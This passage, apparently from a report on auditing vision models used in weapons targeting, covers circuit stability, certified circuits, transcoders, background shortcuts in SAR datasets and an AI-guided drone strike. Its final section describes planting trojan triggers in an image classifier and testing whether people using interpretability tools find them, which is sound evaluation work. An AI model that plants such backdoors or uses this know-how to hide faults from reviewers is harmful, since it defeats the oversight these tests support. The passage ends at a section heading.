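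The researchers attribute this to redundancy in the model. Suppose heads A and B both pass on the signal for stripes, and the zebra logit is 4 if at least one of them does and 1 if neither does. If the search tests head A first, removing its edge changes nothing, so the search discards it. Removing head B's edge then lowers the logit by 3, so the search keeps B. If it had tested B first, it would have kept A. Either circuit is faithful but leaves out half of the mechanism.

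Circuits for the same class agreed more as the number of photographs rose from 8 to 128, so some of the disagreement probably comes from having too few photographs rather than from redundancy. In both models, edges that start at attention heads were the least stable. These edges carry information gathered from other patches, which a model needs to combine a gun barrel in one patch with tracks in another.

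A developer can reduce the problem by repeating the search and reporting how often each edge appears. In the 20 searches, 34.5 per cent of edges appeared at least 90 per cent of the time. Circuits for similar classes overlap more than circuits for unrelated ones. The revolver circuit, for example, is closest to the rifle and assault rifle circuits. Repeated searches give a baseline for judging this overlap. If a "tank" circuit overlaps with a "tractor" circuit as much as it does with another "tank" circuit, the search hasn't found what separates tanks from tractors.

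### Votes, abstentions and a radius

Anani and colleagues turn repeated searching into a rule with a mathematical guarantee. Their method, Certified Circuits, works with any circuit search, and on image models they used it like this:

1. Take 50 photographs of a class.
2. Delete each one with probability 0.6, which leaves about 20.
3. Run the search on the rest and note which parts of the model it selects.
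4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a thousand times with new random deletions.
5. Include a part if more than 95 per cent of the searches selected it. Exclude it if more than 95 per cent left it out. In all other cases abstain, which also keeps the part out of the circuit.

The thousand searches take only about 2.4 times as long as one, because the software scores each photograph once and reuses the scores. The guarantee has a radius r, the number of photographs that somebody could add, remove or replace without overturning a verdict:

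r = log(1.5 − τ) ÷ log(p), rounded down

Here τ is the share of votes required and p is the probability of deleting each photograph.

To derive the formula, suppose somebody changes r photographs. The changes can't affect a search if the random deletions remove all r photographs, which happens with probability pʳ. The vote share can therefore fall by at most 1 − pʳ. A part that had more than τ of the votes keeps its majority as long as τ − (1 − pʳ) is at least 0.5, which means pʳ is at least 1.5 − τ. Taking logarithms gives the formula.

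With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.9, log(0.55) ÷ log(0.9) is 5.67, which is rounded down to give a radius of 5. But for their main results on image models, Anani and colleagues used p = 0.6. The quotient is then 1.17 and the radius is 1, so the guarantee covers a change to only one photograph out of 50.

A larger radius requires deleting more photographs, so the experiment didn't use one. With p = 0.9, only about five of the 50 would remain for each search. A radius of 59 worked well on ResNet-101, a convolutional network, with 1,000 photographs per class. A defence contractor should have that many pictures of a common vehicle, so a buyer can reasonably ask for a radius well above 1.

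The proof shows that each certified part keeps its majority, which is slightly weaker than showing that the circuit stays the same. With p = 0.6, changing one photograph could lower a part's share from 95 to 55 per cent. The part would still have a majority, but a new run with the same 95 per cent threshold would abstain on it.

### Why the circuits beat the model

Anani and colleagues report large gains under distribution shift. They found circuits on ordinary ImageNet photographs and tested them on other sets, including photographs with unusual poses, backgrounds or weather, blurred photographs, and natural photographs that other researchers had collected because they fool standard classifiers. These are the accuracy figures for ResNet-101:

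| Test images | Full model | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| Unusual poses, backgrounds and weather | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| Blurred photographs | 57% | 72% | 92% |
| Photographs that fool classifiers | 7% | 60% | 94% |

The test doesn't show that the certified circuit is a much better classifier than the model, though a buyer might conclude that it does. Each class has its own circuit, which is tested only on images of that class. Choosing the "crocodile" circuit for a picture of a crocodile already supplies the answer, and the parts of the model that would have raised another class's score are inactive. The drone has no advance information about which circuit to use. The test on ordinary photographs also reuses the images from the circuit search.

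Like the pruned circuits that outscored their network, these circuits are unfaithful to the model. The circuits are nearly always right on the photographs that fool classifiers, where the full model is nearly always wrong, so they can't explain its errors. Their advantage over ordinary circuits also nearly disappears on a base vision transformer, where the best accuracies of the two kinds differ by at most about 2 percentage points.

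Abstention makes the circuit less complete, which should concern a weapons reviewer. For the class "digital watch", the units on which the method abstained responded mainly to hands and wrists. Anani and colleagues count this as a success, since wrists aren't watches and the circuit improved without those units. But the units are still in the model. If the model relies on wrists to recognise watches, the certified circuit omits that shortcut because the evidence for it varied between samples. A reviewer should ask for the list of abstentions and read it before the circuit.

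Redundancy can cause the same loss. Suppose a developer combines certification with a search like Vi-CD's, and two heads carry the same signal. If each search keeps only one of the two, depending on the photographs, each head might get about half the votes. The method would then abstain on both and leave them out of the circuit, although the model needs at least one. Anani and colleagues warn that people could mistake a certified explanation for a complete account of the model's behaviour.

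### Replacing the small networks

Researchers can test completeness directly by replacing part of the model with an interpretable copy and checking whether the whole model still works. A transcoder can be that copy for the small networks in a transformer. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, it learns to produce a small network's output from that network's input, using a few active features.

Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained a version in which features found at one layer can also contribute to the outputs of later layers. The copy of layer j's output is

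ŷ_j = Σ over layers i ≤ j of z_i·W(i→j)

where z_i lists the feature values at layer i and W(i→j) is a grid of learned weights that turns them into a contribution to layer j. Because the output is a sum, a researcher can calculate how much of it came from each earlier layer. The researchers trained these copies on CLIP image models with 12 layers. In the version that fitted the larger-patch model best, 128 features were active at a time for each patch.

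The definition implies that a copy with 16 features for each of the 768 activations per patch has about 850 million weights, roughly ten times as many as the model. The copy can still be useful because only a few features are active for any patch, but it is not a short explanation.

On a set of small photographs, the copies explained at least 96 per cent of the variance in the outputs of the first and last layers, but only about 86 per cent around the eighth to tenth layers. The table gives the accuracy of the model with the larger patches on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes when the copies replaced different parts of it.

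| What the copies replaced | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.4% |
| Only the extra vector used for classification, in all 12 layers | 80.9% |
| All vectors, last 5 layers | 80.4% |
| All vectors, last 9 layers | 75.4% |
| All vectors, all 12 layers | 68.9% |

Replacing the last five layers did no harm, even though they include the layers that the copies fit worst. Replacing the early layers did, although the copies fit some of them almost perfectly. A small error in an early layer passes through every later layer, so each later copy receives distorted input unlike anything in its training data. Explained variance for single layers is therefore a poor guide to whether the whole explanation works.

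The second row shows how a contractor could truthfully make a misleading claim. Accuracy stayed the same when copies replaced the original networks in all 12 layers, but the copies processed only the single vector that the model uses to classify the image. The original networks still processed every image patch, where a turret or gun barrel would first appear. A buyer should ask for the figure in the last row.

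Chatzoudis and colleagues got better results from a model with smaller patches. When they replaced everything, its accuracy fell from 84.3 to 83.1 per cent with the best of three types of copy and to 70.8 per cent with the worst.

A fall of 11.5 percentage points means that at least 11.5 per cent of the images went from a correct label to a wrong one. More labels could have changed, because some images may have gone from wrong to right. The listed features don't account for what the original model did on any of these images. Even a perfect copy would explain only part of the mechanism, because it covers only the small networks. The original attention heads still move information between patches, and Chatzoudis and colleagues leave them to future work.

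Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) instead keep the error visible in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*. They trained a transcoder for each layer of the language part of Gemma-3-4B, a model that answers questions about pictures. Their circuits include separate error nodes for the difference between each small network's output and its transcoder's output. The contributions then add up properly, but nobody can say what an error node represents. Kim and colleagues also use error nodes, and one of these contributes to their circuit for a feature that responds to the left side of objects. If a large part of the evidence for "armoured vehicle" passes through such nodes, the developer hasn't explained the decision.

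Yang and colleagues also fix the attention weights at their values for one input, so that each contribution becomes a simple product. The resulting graph describes only that input. It can't be used to predict what would happen if a tree hid the turret, since the attention weights would then change.

### Blurred and noisy images

Targeting cameras often produce poor images, so developers train their models further on degraded ones. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied what this changes inside a base vision transformer. They trained each copy of the model on 10,000 images with either blur or random noise at one of three strengths, then tested the copies on 1,000 new images.

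Training on the strongest blur raised accuracy on blurred images from 64.9 to 75.3 per cent. Training on either blur or noise made almost no difference to accuracy on the other, and accuracy on ordinary images stayed about the same. A developer who has made a model robust to blur therefore can't assume it is also robust to sensor noise.

The researchers then looked for the cause of the improvement. They applied the model's final classification step to the activations after each layer, to see what label the model would give if it stopped there. After the extra training, the correct label appeared in earlier layers than before. This suggests that the training changed how the middle and later layers process the image. But the training presumably changed the final classification step as well, and that alone could shift the result for every layer.

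Gao and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on the next-to-last layer and compared the features of each image with those of its blurred version. If the extra training had taught the model to represent blurred images like sharp ones, the two sets of features should have become more alike, but they hardly did. The researchers conclude that the improvement may not be closely tied to fundamental differences in what the model represents, and they leave finding the cause to future work.

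The comparison could have missed a change because it covers one layer and summarises thousands of features in a single similarity score. A large change in a few important features might barely affect that score. Either way, the model's accuracy on blurred images rose by 10 percentage points, and an inspection of its features didn't reveal why. If a contractor retrains a targeting model between deliveries and presents a similar comparison as proof that nothing important has changed, the buyer should ask for the full set of tests again.

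## Applying the methods to radar and drone imagery

Most interpretability research on vision models uses everyday photographs, which researchers and volunteers recognise easily. Targeting models also process radar images, which few people can read. Synthetic aperture radar works at night and in any weather. It sends out pulses from many points along a flight path and combines the echoes into an image in which bright pixels mark ground that returned a strong echo. A tank appears as a cluster of bright points with a dark shadow behind it, where the vehicle blocked the beam. The outline of its turret or gun barrel is often missing.

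For more than twenty years, radar researchers have tested whether their classifiers recognise the vehicle or something else in the image. They found a large shortcut, almost entirely without examining the models' internals.

### MSTAR and its clutter

Much of this research uses MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a public set of radar images that the US Air Force Research Laboratory, the defence research agency DARPA and Sandia National Laboratory produced in 1995 and 1996. The usual version covers ten vehicle types, including the T-62 and T-72 tanks, several armoured personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. Each image shows one vehicle at the centre. In the standard test, researchers train a classifier on images taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees (the depression angle) and test it on images taken at 15 degrees. Deep networks now classify about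 99 per cent of the test images correctly.

The ground around the vehicles makes this score hard to interpret. Grass and soil also return echoes, which radar engineers call clutter. In 2004, Schumacher and Rosenbach showed that several recognition methods scored well because the training and test images contained identical clutter, as *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) recounts. The survey *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020) reports that most studies leave out the dataset's decoy object. Those studies' accuracy figures therefore don't show whether a classifier would label a harmless object a tank.

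Outsiders can't fully explain why the clutter differs between vehicle types, because the collection details that might explain it aren't public. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) points out that all the scenes were flat grassland, but that the plants' echoes vary with their height, density and water content. The crews may have parked each vehicle on one spot and recorded it there at both angles, which would give each type its own patch of grass in both sets of images. That is a guess, but it fits the identical clutter.

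For *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition*, Ramirez, Overman and colleagues (2026) assembled an eleven-class dataset in which the images of the BMP-2, BTR-60 and BTR-70 come from Redstone Arsenal in 1995 and all the others from Eglin Air Force Base in 1996. These three are the only armoured troop carriers in the set, so a model could separate troop carriers from tanks, trucks and howitzers by recognising the site. Ramirez and colleagues warn that this may skew results. But a classifier that recognised only the site could correctly identify at most one vehicle type per site, which is two types in ten, or about 20 per cent of the images. Classifiers do far better than that using only the ground in the images.

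### With the vehicle removed

Shaya blacked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of every MSTAR image, leaving a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, and trained a modern convolutional network, ConvNeXt-Small, on these frames. The network classified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for guessing. The vehicle's shadow probably doesn't explain this. At a radar depression angle of 15 degrees, a shadow is nearly four times as long as the vehicle is tall, so some of it might show around a smaller square. But widening the square from 64 pixels to 96 lowered accuracy only from 74.9 to 73.3 per cent.

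Other researchers trained a network normally and changed only the test images. Belloni, Aouf and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, blacked out the ground, the vehicle or the shadow. Geng and colleagues, whose work Shaya summarises, replaced the ground with other ground.

| Experiment on MSTAR | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Shaya: train and test without the vehicle | 73.3% |
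| Shaya: train and test on the vehicle and the ground next to it | 98.5% |
| Belloni and colleagues: black out the ground after normal training | 33% |
| Belloni and colleagues: black out the vehicle after normal training | 27% |
| Geng and colleagues: swap the ground after normal training | 50–60% |

Shaya's networks were trained on the masked images, so the first row shows that the ground contains enough information to separate the vehicle types, but not that a network trained on whole images uses that information. To test that, a reviewer needs to run altered images through a network that is already trained, as in the last three rows. The 33 per cent probably exaggerates the network's dependence on the ground, because it was never trained on vehicles surrounded by black. Swapping in real ground is a fairer test, and accuracy still fell by around 40 points.

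The second row suggests that the network didn't need the ground, although a 64-pixel square still contains plenty of it, since these vehicles are only 20 to 33 pixels long at a resolution of 30 centimetres. Heiligers and Huizing (2018), whose work Shaya also describes, used only the vehicle's pixels and still reached 97.2 per cent. Ordinary training therefore produced networks that relied on the grass even though the vehicle alone would have been enough.

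Belloni and colleagues also mapped which parts of the vehicle matter. They turned all the vehicles of one type to face the same way, slid a black square of 11 by 11 pixels across the images, and recorded the share of correct labels at each position. The top of the vehicle and the areas facing the radar mattered a lot, though the pattern varied with vehicle type and orientation. A developer could use such a map to tell a buyer truthfully that the model depends on the turret, even though the same model might lose 65 points if the grass were removed.

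### Dividing the score among regions

To measure how much a network relies on clutter with a single number, Li and colleagues divided each image into vehicle, shadow and clutter, and calculated how much each region contributes to the logit of the correct class. The regions interact, so the contribution of the clutter depends on what else is visible. To account for this, they used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The method adds the regions in every possible order and averages how much the logit rises when a given region is added.

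Suppose the logit is 3 with only the clutter, 4 with only the vehicle and 9 with both, and that the shadow always adds 1. The clutter raises the logit by 3 if it is added before the vehicle and by 5 if it is added after, so its value is the average, 4. The vehicle raises the logit by 4 if it is added before the clutter and by 6 if it is added after, so its value is 5. With 1 for the shadow, the total is 10, and the clutter's share is 40 per cent.

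The researchers did this for eight networks and averaged five runs of each. The table shows four of them.

| Network | Parameters | Clutter | Vehicle | Shadow | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-CNN | 2.6 million | 27% | 53% | 20% | 97.2% |
| A-ConvNet | 0.3 million | 36% | 45% | 20% | 95.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.5 million | 38% | 36% | 26% | 98.0% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 27.8 million | 50% | 27% | 23% | 98.2% |

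In four of the eight networks, the clutter contributed more than the vehicle. The network with the highest test accuracy also relied most on clutter, so a buyer choosing by MSTAR score would have picked it. The exact shares depend on what replaces a hidden region (the researchers used faint random noise) and on outlines from 3D models that don't always match the radar image.

Li and colleagues then looked for the property of the clutter that the networks were using. One candidate was the signal-to-clutter ratio, which compares the average brightness of the vehicle with that of the ground:

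SCR = 20 · log₁₀(vehicle brightness ÷ clutter brightness)

Each vehicle type had a characteristic ratio of vehicle brightness to clutter brightness, which was much the same in the training and test images. To remove this cue, the researchers drew a random ratio for each image, for example between 11 and 14 decibels, and rescaled only the clutter to match. An image that started at 17 decibels and drew 11 would have clutter twice as bright. The clutter then contributed less to the networks' decisions, so the ratio partly explained why they relied on it. The larger networks still used the clutter, presumably through its texture, which rescaling doesn't change.

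For the four vehicle types with the lowest ratios, the vehicle region counted against the correct answer in A-ConvNet, so hiding the vehicle would have helped the network classify it correctly.

### New scenes and missing angles

The problem also appears in ATRNet-STAR, a newer and much larger dataset than the thirty-year-old MSTAR, with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes. On its standard test, where training and test images come from the same scenes, Shaya's network still reached 63.3 per cent accuracy when a black square replaced the vehicle, against 2.5 per cent for guessing. A control network given only the position of the square reached 5.2 per cent, so the vehicle's placement in the frame explains very little of that accuracy.

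ATRNet-STAR also has a test in which the classifier learns from two simple scenes and then meets three cluttered ones:

| What the network saw | Accuracy in the training scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Ground only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle and the ground next to it | 94.7% | 30.8% |

Hiding most of the ground raised accuracy in new scenes by 8 points, which is good evidence that the network trained on whole images used the ground and that this hurt its accuracy. But using the ground explains only part of the failure, because the network given little ground also lost 64 points. Some of that loss may still come from the background. The visible square was 80 by 80 pixels and the typical box around a vehicle is 45 by 45, so about two-thirds of the "vehicle" input was outside the box.

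Training on more radar images didn't help either. SARATR-X, a foundation model (a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks), learned from about 180,000 radar images. It matched ConvNeXt on whole images and did 4 to 6 points better on ground alone, but it reached only 16.8 per cent in new scenes. Shaya concludes that SARATR-X relies more on the background. The ground-only test shows that the model can extract more from the ground, but not whether it does so when a vehicle is visible, because it was also trained on ground alone for that comparison.

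Shaya also tested a fault caused by gaps in the reference libraries that armed forces compare radar images with. Shaya trained a network on images of 40 vehicle types at 15 degrees, added images at 60 degrees for only 30 of them, and tested at 60 degrees. Adding the 60-degree images lowered accuracy on the other ten types from 22.4 per cent to 9.0 per cent. The network assigned 89.5 per cent of the images of those ten types to one of the 30 types with 60-degree images, which accounts for nearly all its errors on them.

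Shaya suggests that the network learned to treat the look of a 60-degree image as a sign that the vehicle is one of the 30. The evidence for this mechanism comes only from the network's outputs. A researcher could test it by finding the direction in the activations that represents depression angle, removing it, and checking whether accuracy on the missing types recovers. Even without that test, software can compare the radar's angle, which is always known, with the angles in the library and send the image to an analyst if the gap is large for any candidate type.

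### How little of this came from inside the model

Masking, swapping clutter and calculating Shapley values all change the image and record the output. They show which regions the output depends on, but not how the network processes them. Heiligers and Huizing came closer to showing this in 2018 with Grad-CAM, whose heat maps fell on clutter for six of the ten MSTAR types. Belloni and colleagues studied which filters were active and found that deeper filters respond more specifically to one vehicle type and orientation, although nobody had trained the network to recognise orientation. This is evidence that the network represents orientation internally, but not that its classifications depend on it.

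The MSTAR case therefore weakens the argument that reviewers need mechanistic methods to find hidden shortcuts. Researchers found the clutter shortcut with ordinary tests in 2004, before deep networks dominated the field. But clutter is an obvious thing to check, and a mask can only test a region that somebody has thought to draw. The brightness ratio isn't a region, and Li and colleagues found it because they thought to compare it across vehicle types.

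Shaya's review of the background problem lists neither circuit tracing nor sparse autoencoders, but it covers only that problem, so someone may have published a study that applies these methods to a military detector. Sharma's sparse-feature study used public photographs of aircraft, not sensor images from a weapon. Studying a fielded targeting model would require its weights and probably its imagery, which armed forces and contractors rarely release, so such studies may exist in secret. A developer who claims that one exists should be ready to show it to the buyer.

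### Building radar physics into the model

Some researchers try to build readable features into the classifier from the start, much as concept bottleneck models do with named parts. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR*, take their features from radar physics. At high frequencies, the echo from a vehicle is approximately the sum of echoes from a limited number of scattering centres, which are points or edges that reflect strongly. A model of each one includes its strength, position, length L, orientation and a number α that describes how its echo changes with radar frequency. The shape follows from α and L:

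| Shape | α | L |
|---|---|---|
| Dihedral (two plates that meet at an angle) | 1 | above 0 |
| Trihedral (three plates that meet in a corner) | 1 | 0 |
| Cylinder | 0.5 | above 0 |
| Sphere | 0 | 0 |
| Diffraction at a corner | −1 | 0 |

The method then works like this:

1. Fit scattering centres to the radar signal until their sum comes close to the measured one.
2. Sort the centres into groups, either by the shapes that the theory names or by similarity alone, and turn each group back into an image.
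3. Run the original radar image and the group images through a deep network.
4. Train a module that splits the network's features for the original image into parts, each of which resembles the features of one group.
5. Split these parts further with a matrix factorisation, which approximates a grid of numbers as a product of smaller grids.
6. Compute the label as a weighted sum of the resulting components.

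A reviewer can read the group images and the weights in the last step. She might learn that dihedrals add more to the score for one truck than cylinders do. But the network in step 3 and the module in step 4 are as opaque as any other. A component named "dihedral" is a learned pattern of activations that training has pushed towards the features of the dihedral image. The two only need to be similar, so the component may also carry information about clutter, just as a bottleneck model's score for "tracks" can carry information about snow. If the developer groups the centres by similarity alone, the groups don't even have physical names.

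Shape names such as "dihedral" and "cylinder" depend on small differences in how the echo's strength changes with frequency. A resolution of 30 centimetres requires a band about 500 megahertz wide, and these radars operate at around 10 gigahertz, so the frequency varies by only about 2.5 per cent on either side of the centre. From the centre to the top of the band, the echo strengthens by 2.5 per cent for a dihedral and 1.2 per cent for a cylinder, so noise could easily cause one to be mistaken for the other.

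Wang, Xu and colleagues report better recognition on four benchmark datasets and with several network designs, so by their account readability does not reduce accuracy. A buyer should be cautious about that claim, because if a benchmark has the same clutter in its training and test images, the clutter can make up for information the vehicle features have lost and hide a drop in accuracy. She needs to compare the same network with and without the decomposition, on scenes that neither version has seen.

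### Features that people can't name

Many interpretability methods end with a person looking at images and naming what they show. Belloni and colleagues note that an untrained person can't tell different targets apart in radar images, and Ramirez and colleagues say that an analyst may need months of training and years of practice. If a sparse feature is active on 50 images that all show three bright points in a bent line, an analyst might recognise the corner of a turret or might see only the points. Infrared imagery poses a milder version of this problem, since a vehicle's heat pattern depends on whether its engine has been running.

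Automatic naming is unlikely to work well for radar features soon. Tools such as SemanticLens rely on models like CLIP, and in Shaya's early tests on MSTAR, features from CLIP and its radar version, SARCLIP, did much worse than networks trained for the task. A reviewer can still test a feature that has no name by turning it off to see which labels change, or by replacing the ground in the image to see whether the feature stays active. She can then determine whether the feature responds to the vehicle, which is often what she wants to know.

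### Finding and following the target

An MSTAR classifier receives a small picture with a vehicle already in the middle, but a real system has to find the vehicle first. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the classic design, which dates from 1993. It scans a large scene for candidate regions, discards the ones that look like natural clutter, and classifies the rest. An explanation of the classifier can't show why the scan missed a vehicle.

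Some of these steps are simple enough to understand without interpretability research. A traditional scanning rule, constant false alarm rate (CFAR), flags a pixel if it is much brighter than its surroundings. If the threshold is five times the average brightness of the nearby ground, the rule flags a vehicle of brightness 100 on dry grass of brightness 10, where the threshold is 50, but not on rough ground of brightness 30, where it is 150. The rule depends on the background by design. Modern detectors often replace it with a learned network, whose dependence on the background is as hard to interpret as the rest of the network.

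A detector outputs box coordinates as well as class scores, but the circuit methods researchers have tried on image models mostly explain the class scores. A detector that labels a target correctly but misplaces the box may direct a munition to a neighboring house, so a reviewer should repeat the patching experiments with the coordinates as the output.

Tracking software then combines the detector's results across frames. Suppose it locks on when the detector finds the vehicle in at least three of five frames. If the detector succeeds in 60 per cent of frames, and frames are independent, the software locks on 68 per cent of the time. If a shortcut, such as relying on a dirt road, raises the detector's rate to 80 per cent, the software locks on 94 per cent of the time. Real frames resemble one another, so the actual percentages would differ. Even so, explaining the detector's result on one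 frame will not explain the lock.

### Smaller copies, frequent updates and closed files

Zhou, Liu and colleagues list limits on computing, memory and power among the constraints on airborne systems. Developers often respond by compressing a model, for instance by storing each weight with fewer digits, but compression can change which objects the model detects. If a developer rounds the numbers in the invented tank model to multiples of 1.5, the weights for turret, tracks and snow become 1.5, 1.5 and 3, and the constant becomes −3. A tank on bare ground then scores 0 instead of 0.5, and the model misses it. A tank in snow still scores 3, so the compressed model detects tanks only in snow, whereas the original detected them on bare ground too.

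Compression often limits each weight to 256 possible values. This changes each weight only slightly, but a model has millions of weights and some of its decisions are close to the threshold, so the compressed version can label some images differently. An explanation of the original model may therefore not hold for the compressed one. To test it, the buyer should run the same few thousand images through both versions, count the labels that differ, and repeat the key ablations on the compressed version.

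Retraining causes a similar problem because it can change what individual units respond to, and it happens more often. If a developer retrains every month to keep up with new camouflage, a circuit analysis that takes two months will always describe a model that is no longer in use. Automated tests can keep up with this schedule. A developer could save the images and edits that revealed each known dependence and use them to test every new version, though this only catches faults somebody has already found.

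These methods require the model's weights and a record of what the drone saw. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz complains in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026) that the experts' report to the November treaty conference in Geneva assigns no responsibility to technology companies, which guard their commercial secrets. He also argues that when a drone flies without a radio link, nobody can verify what it saw or targeted, even after the strike. A state can demand the weights in its contracts for the weapons it buys, but the drone must also record what it saw, and the record must survive the explosion.

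### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone hit a wall and exploded in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. In the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) reported that human operators had sent the drone towards a particular gas station. Once close, it chose its exact target itself, most likely propane tanks, according to drone experts and Ukrainian military officials. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

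Investigators reported that the drone had no antennas, so nobody could have been steering it by radio. They also found that it contained a Jetson Orin, a small commercial Nvidia computer, which confirmed the identification from photographs. The computer's contents weren't encrypted, so Ukrainian officials could see the terrain images the drone used to stay on course and code showing what types of object it had been trained to attack.

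The Nvidia module alone shows only that the drone could have run a vision model, since hobbyists and students use the same computer. Bondar called it the best proof that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI, but the code is much stronger evidence. However, the code came from Ukrainian officials, and Outlook India (2026), which says only that the software appears to use visual recognition, notes that Russia hasn't publicly confirmed autonomous targeting.

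Much like documentation, the list of object types shows what the designers wanted the drone to find, just as a label on a unit shows what somebody thinks the unit detects. It doesn't show which features of a propane tank the model responded to, whether the model had recognised a tank before the crash, or what score it gave. To learn this, investigators would need the model's weights, the threshold, the tracking settings and the camera's last frames. Kramer doesn't report that they have these. With the weights alone, they could still learn a good deal by running photographs of the gas station through the model, then running them again with the tanks edited out.

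They could start with a remark by Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, who told Kramer that the drone was a preprogrammed tool "trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". If so, the model was trained on rendered scenes but used on real ones, a distribution shift that makes it more likely to rely on shortcuts. For example, the rendered propane tanks might all be clean and white and stand on flat concrete.

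The city's defenders have had to guess which features the drone's model relies on. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that they have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to disrupt image recognition. This would work against a model that depends on the outline of the tank, but it might do nothing against one that depends on the fuel pumps or the canopy nearby. Anyone with the recovered weights could test the sheeting on photographs before putting it up.

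Even a complete account of the vision model would leave much of the event unexplained. The drone's operators had chosen a gas station as the target, but the drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach and exploded near people sheltering below, so the three victims were probably not its target. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia has been aiming such test flights at civilian objects.

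## Checking whether reviewers find planted faults

Suppose the investigators in Zaporizhzhia had the drone's weights, searched its model for shortcuts and found none. They couldn't tell whether the model had no shortcuts or the search had missed them. To learn how often a search misses, somebody has to hide a known fault in a model and see whether people using the tools find it. Researchers have done this with image classifiers, using faults called trojans or backdoors. The network works normally unless the image contains a particular feature, the trigger, which makes it give a wrong label.

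### Twelve faults in one network

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted twelve trojans in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, four for each of three kinds of trigger. A patch trigger is a small picture added to the photograph. For example, a smiley emoji made the network label photographs "bullfrog" 96 per cent of the time. A style trigger changes the look of the whole image. The network labelled photographs redrawn in the texture of elephant skin "ice cream". A natural trigger is an ordinary object already in the scene. The network labelled photographs containing a fork "cicada" 31 per cent of the time.

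Some of the faults appeared only when a particular trigger was combined with a particular object. The researchers trained the network to label a wallet with a green star as an orangutan, but to ignore the star on other objects. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so a standard test would give little sign of the twelve faults.

The natural triggers most resemble a shortcut that a weapon's vision model might learn. Casper and colleagues compare the fork fault to the way any network trained on ImageNet learns to associate forks with food.

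### Heat maps against an edge detector

The researchers first tested 16 heat-map methods on photographs that already contained a patch trigger, an advantage a reviewer wouldn't have. They measured how well each map matched the area the patch covered, and compared the results with those of a simple edge detector, which marks the outlines in a picture without using the network.

Most of the methods did poorly against the edge detector. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image, beat it consistently on both networks tested. Occlusion has known weaknesses with very small cues, very large cues and cues that act together.

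### Pictures that people had to recognise

The other nine methods need no photographs of the trigger. Each starts from a label and looks for images that push the network towards it. Four are versions of feature visualization, two of which generate images that most activate the output for the class, while the other two generate images that activate units in the layer before it. TABOR tries to reconstruct a trigger directly. An adversarial patch is an image optimized to change the network's label when added to a photograph, and two "feature-level" methods make such patches with an image generator so that they look more like objects. SNAFUE searches a library of real images for ones that the network represents similarly to the generated patches.

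Casper and colleagues showed people ten images per fault and asked which of eight options the images resembled, so guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. A hundred people saw the images from each method, and another hundred saw the images from all nine methods. The table gives the share who chose the true trigger. The columns for the three kinds of fault are averages of the published rates for four faults each.

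| Images shown | Patch | Style | Natural object | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Feature visualization of inner units (better version) | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| Feature visualization of the class output (better version) | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Adversarial patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Feature-level patch, existing method | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| Feature-level patch, new variant | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
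| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| Everything together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

Each method's success varied widely from trigger to trigger, which the averages don't show. With the new feature-level variant, all hundred people recognised the sandwich trigger but only one recognised the fork. With the existing method, 98 recognised the fork. A reviewer could not have known in advance from the pictures which method to trust for which fault. When people saw the pictures from every method, a majority recognised the trigger in six of the twelve cases.

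None of the methods worked for style triggers. TABOR scored 27 per cent, but its images were essentially noise. The researchers suspect that the noise happened to look more like the right option than the wrong ones, which is a weakness of multiple-choice tests. Lucky guesses also raise scores. If everyone who didn't recognise a trigger guessed at random, a score of 49 per cent would mean only a little over 40 per cent recognised it.

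People in this test also had help that a weapons reviewer would not, since the right answer was always among the options and the tools already had the label that the fault produced. For a targeting model with ten classes, a reviewer would have to run the search for all ten, and for 90 pairs of classes if the fault affects only one kind of object.

The poor results for inner units bear most directly on mechanistic transparency. The researchers doubled the activation of each unit in the layer before the output, picked the ten that most raised the score for the faulty label, and made pictures of what those units respond to. People did worse with these pictures than with pictures of the output. Casper and colleagues think networks usually recognise a trigger through several units together, and that pictures of single units add distracting patterns. The methods that worked best need the model's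 weights but only produce an image that changes the label, which doesn't show a reviewer how the model computes that label.

### The 2024 competition

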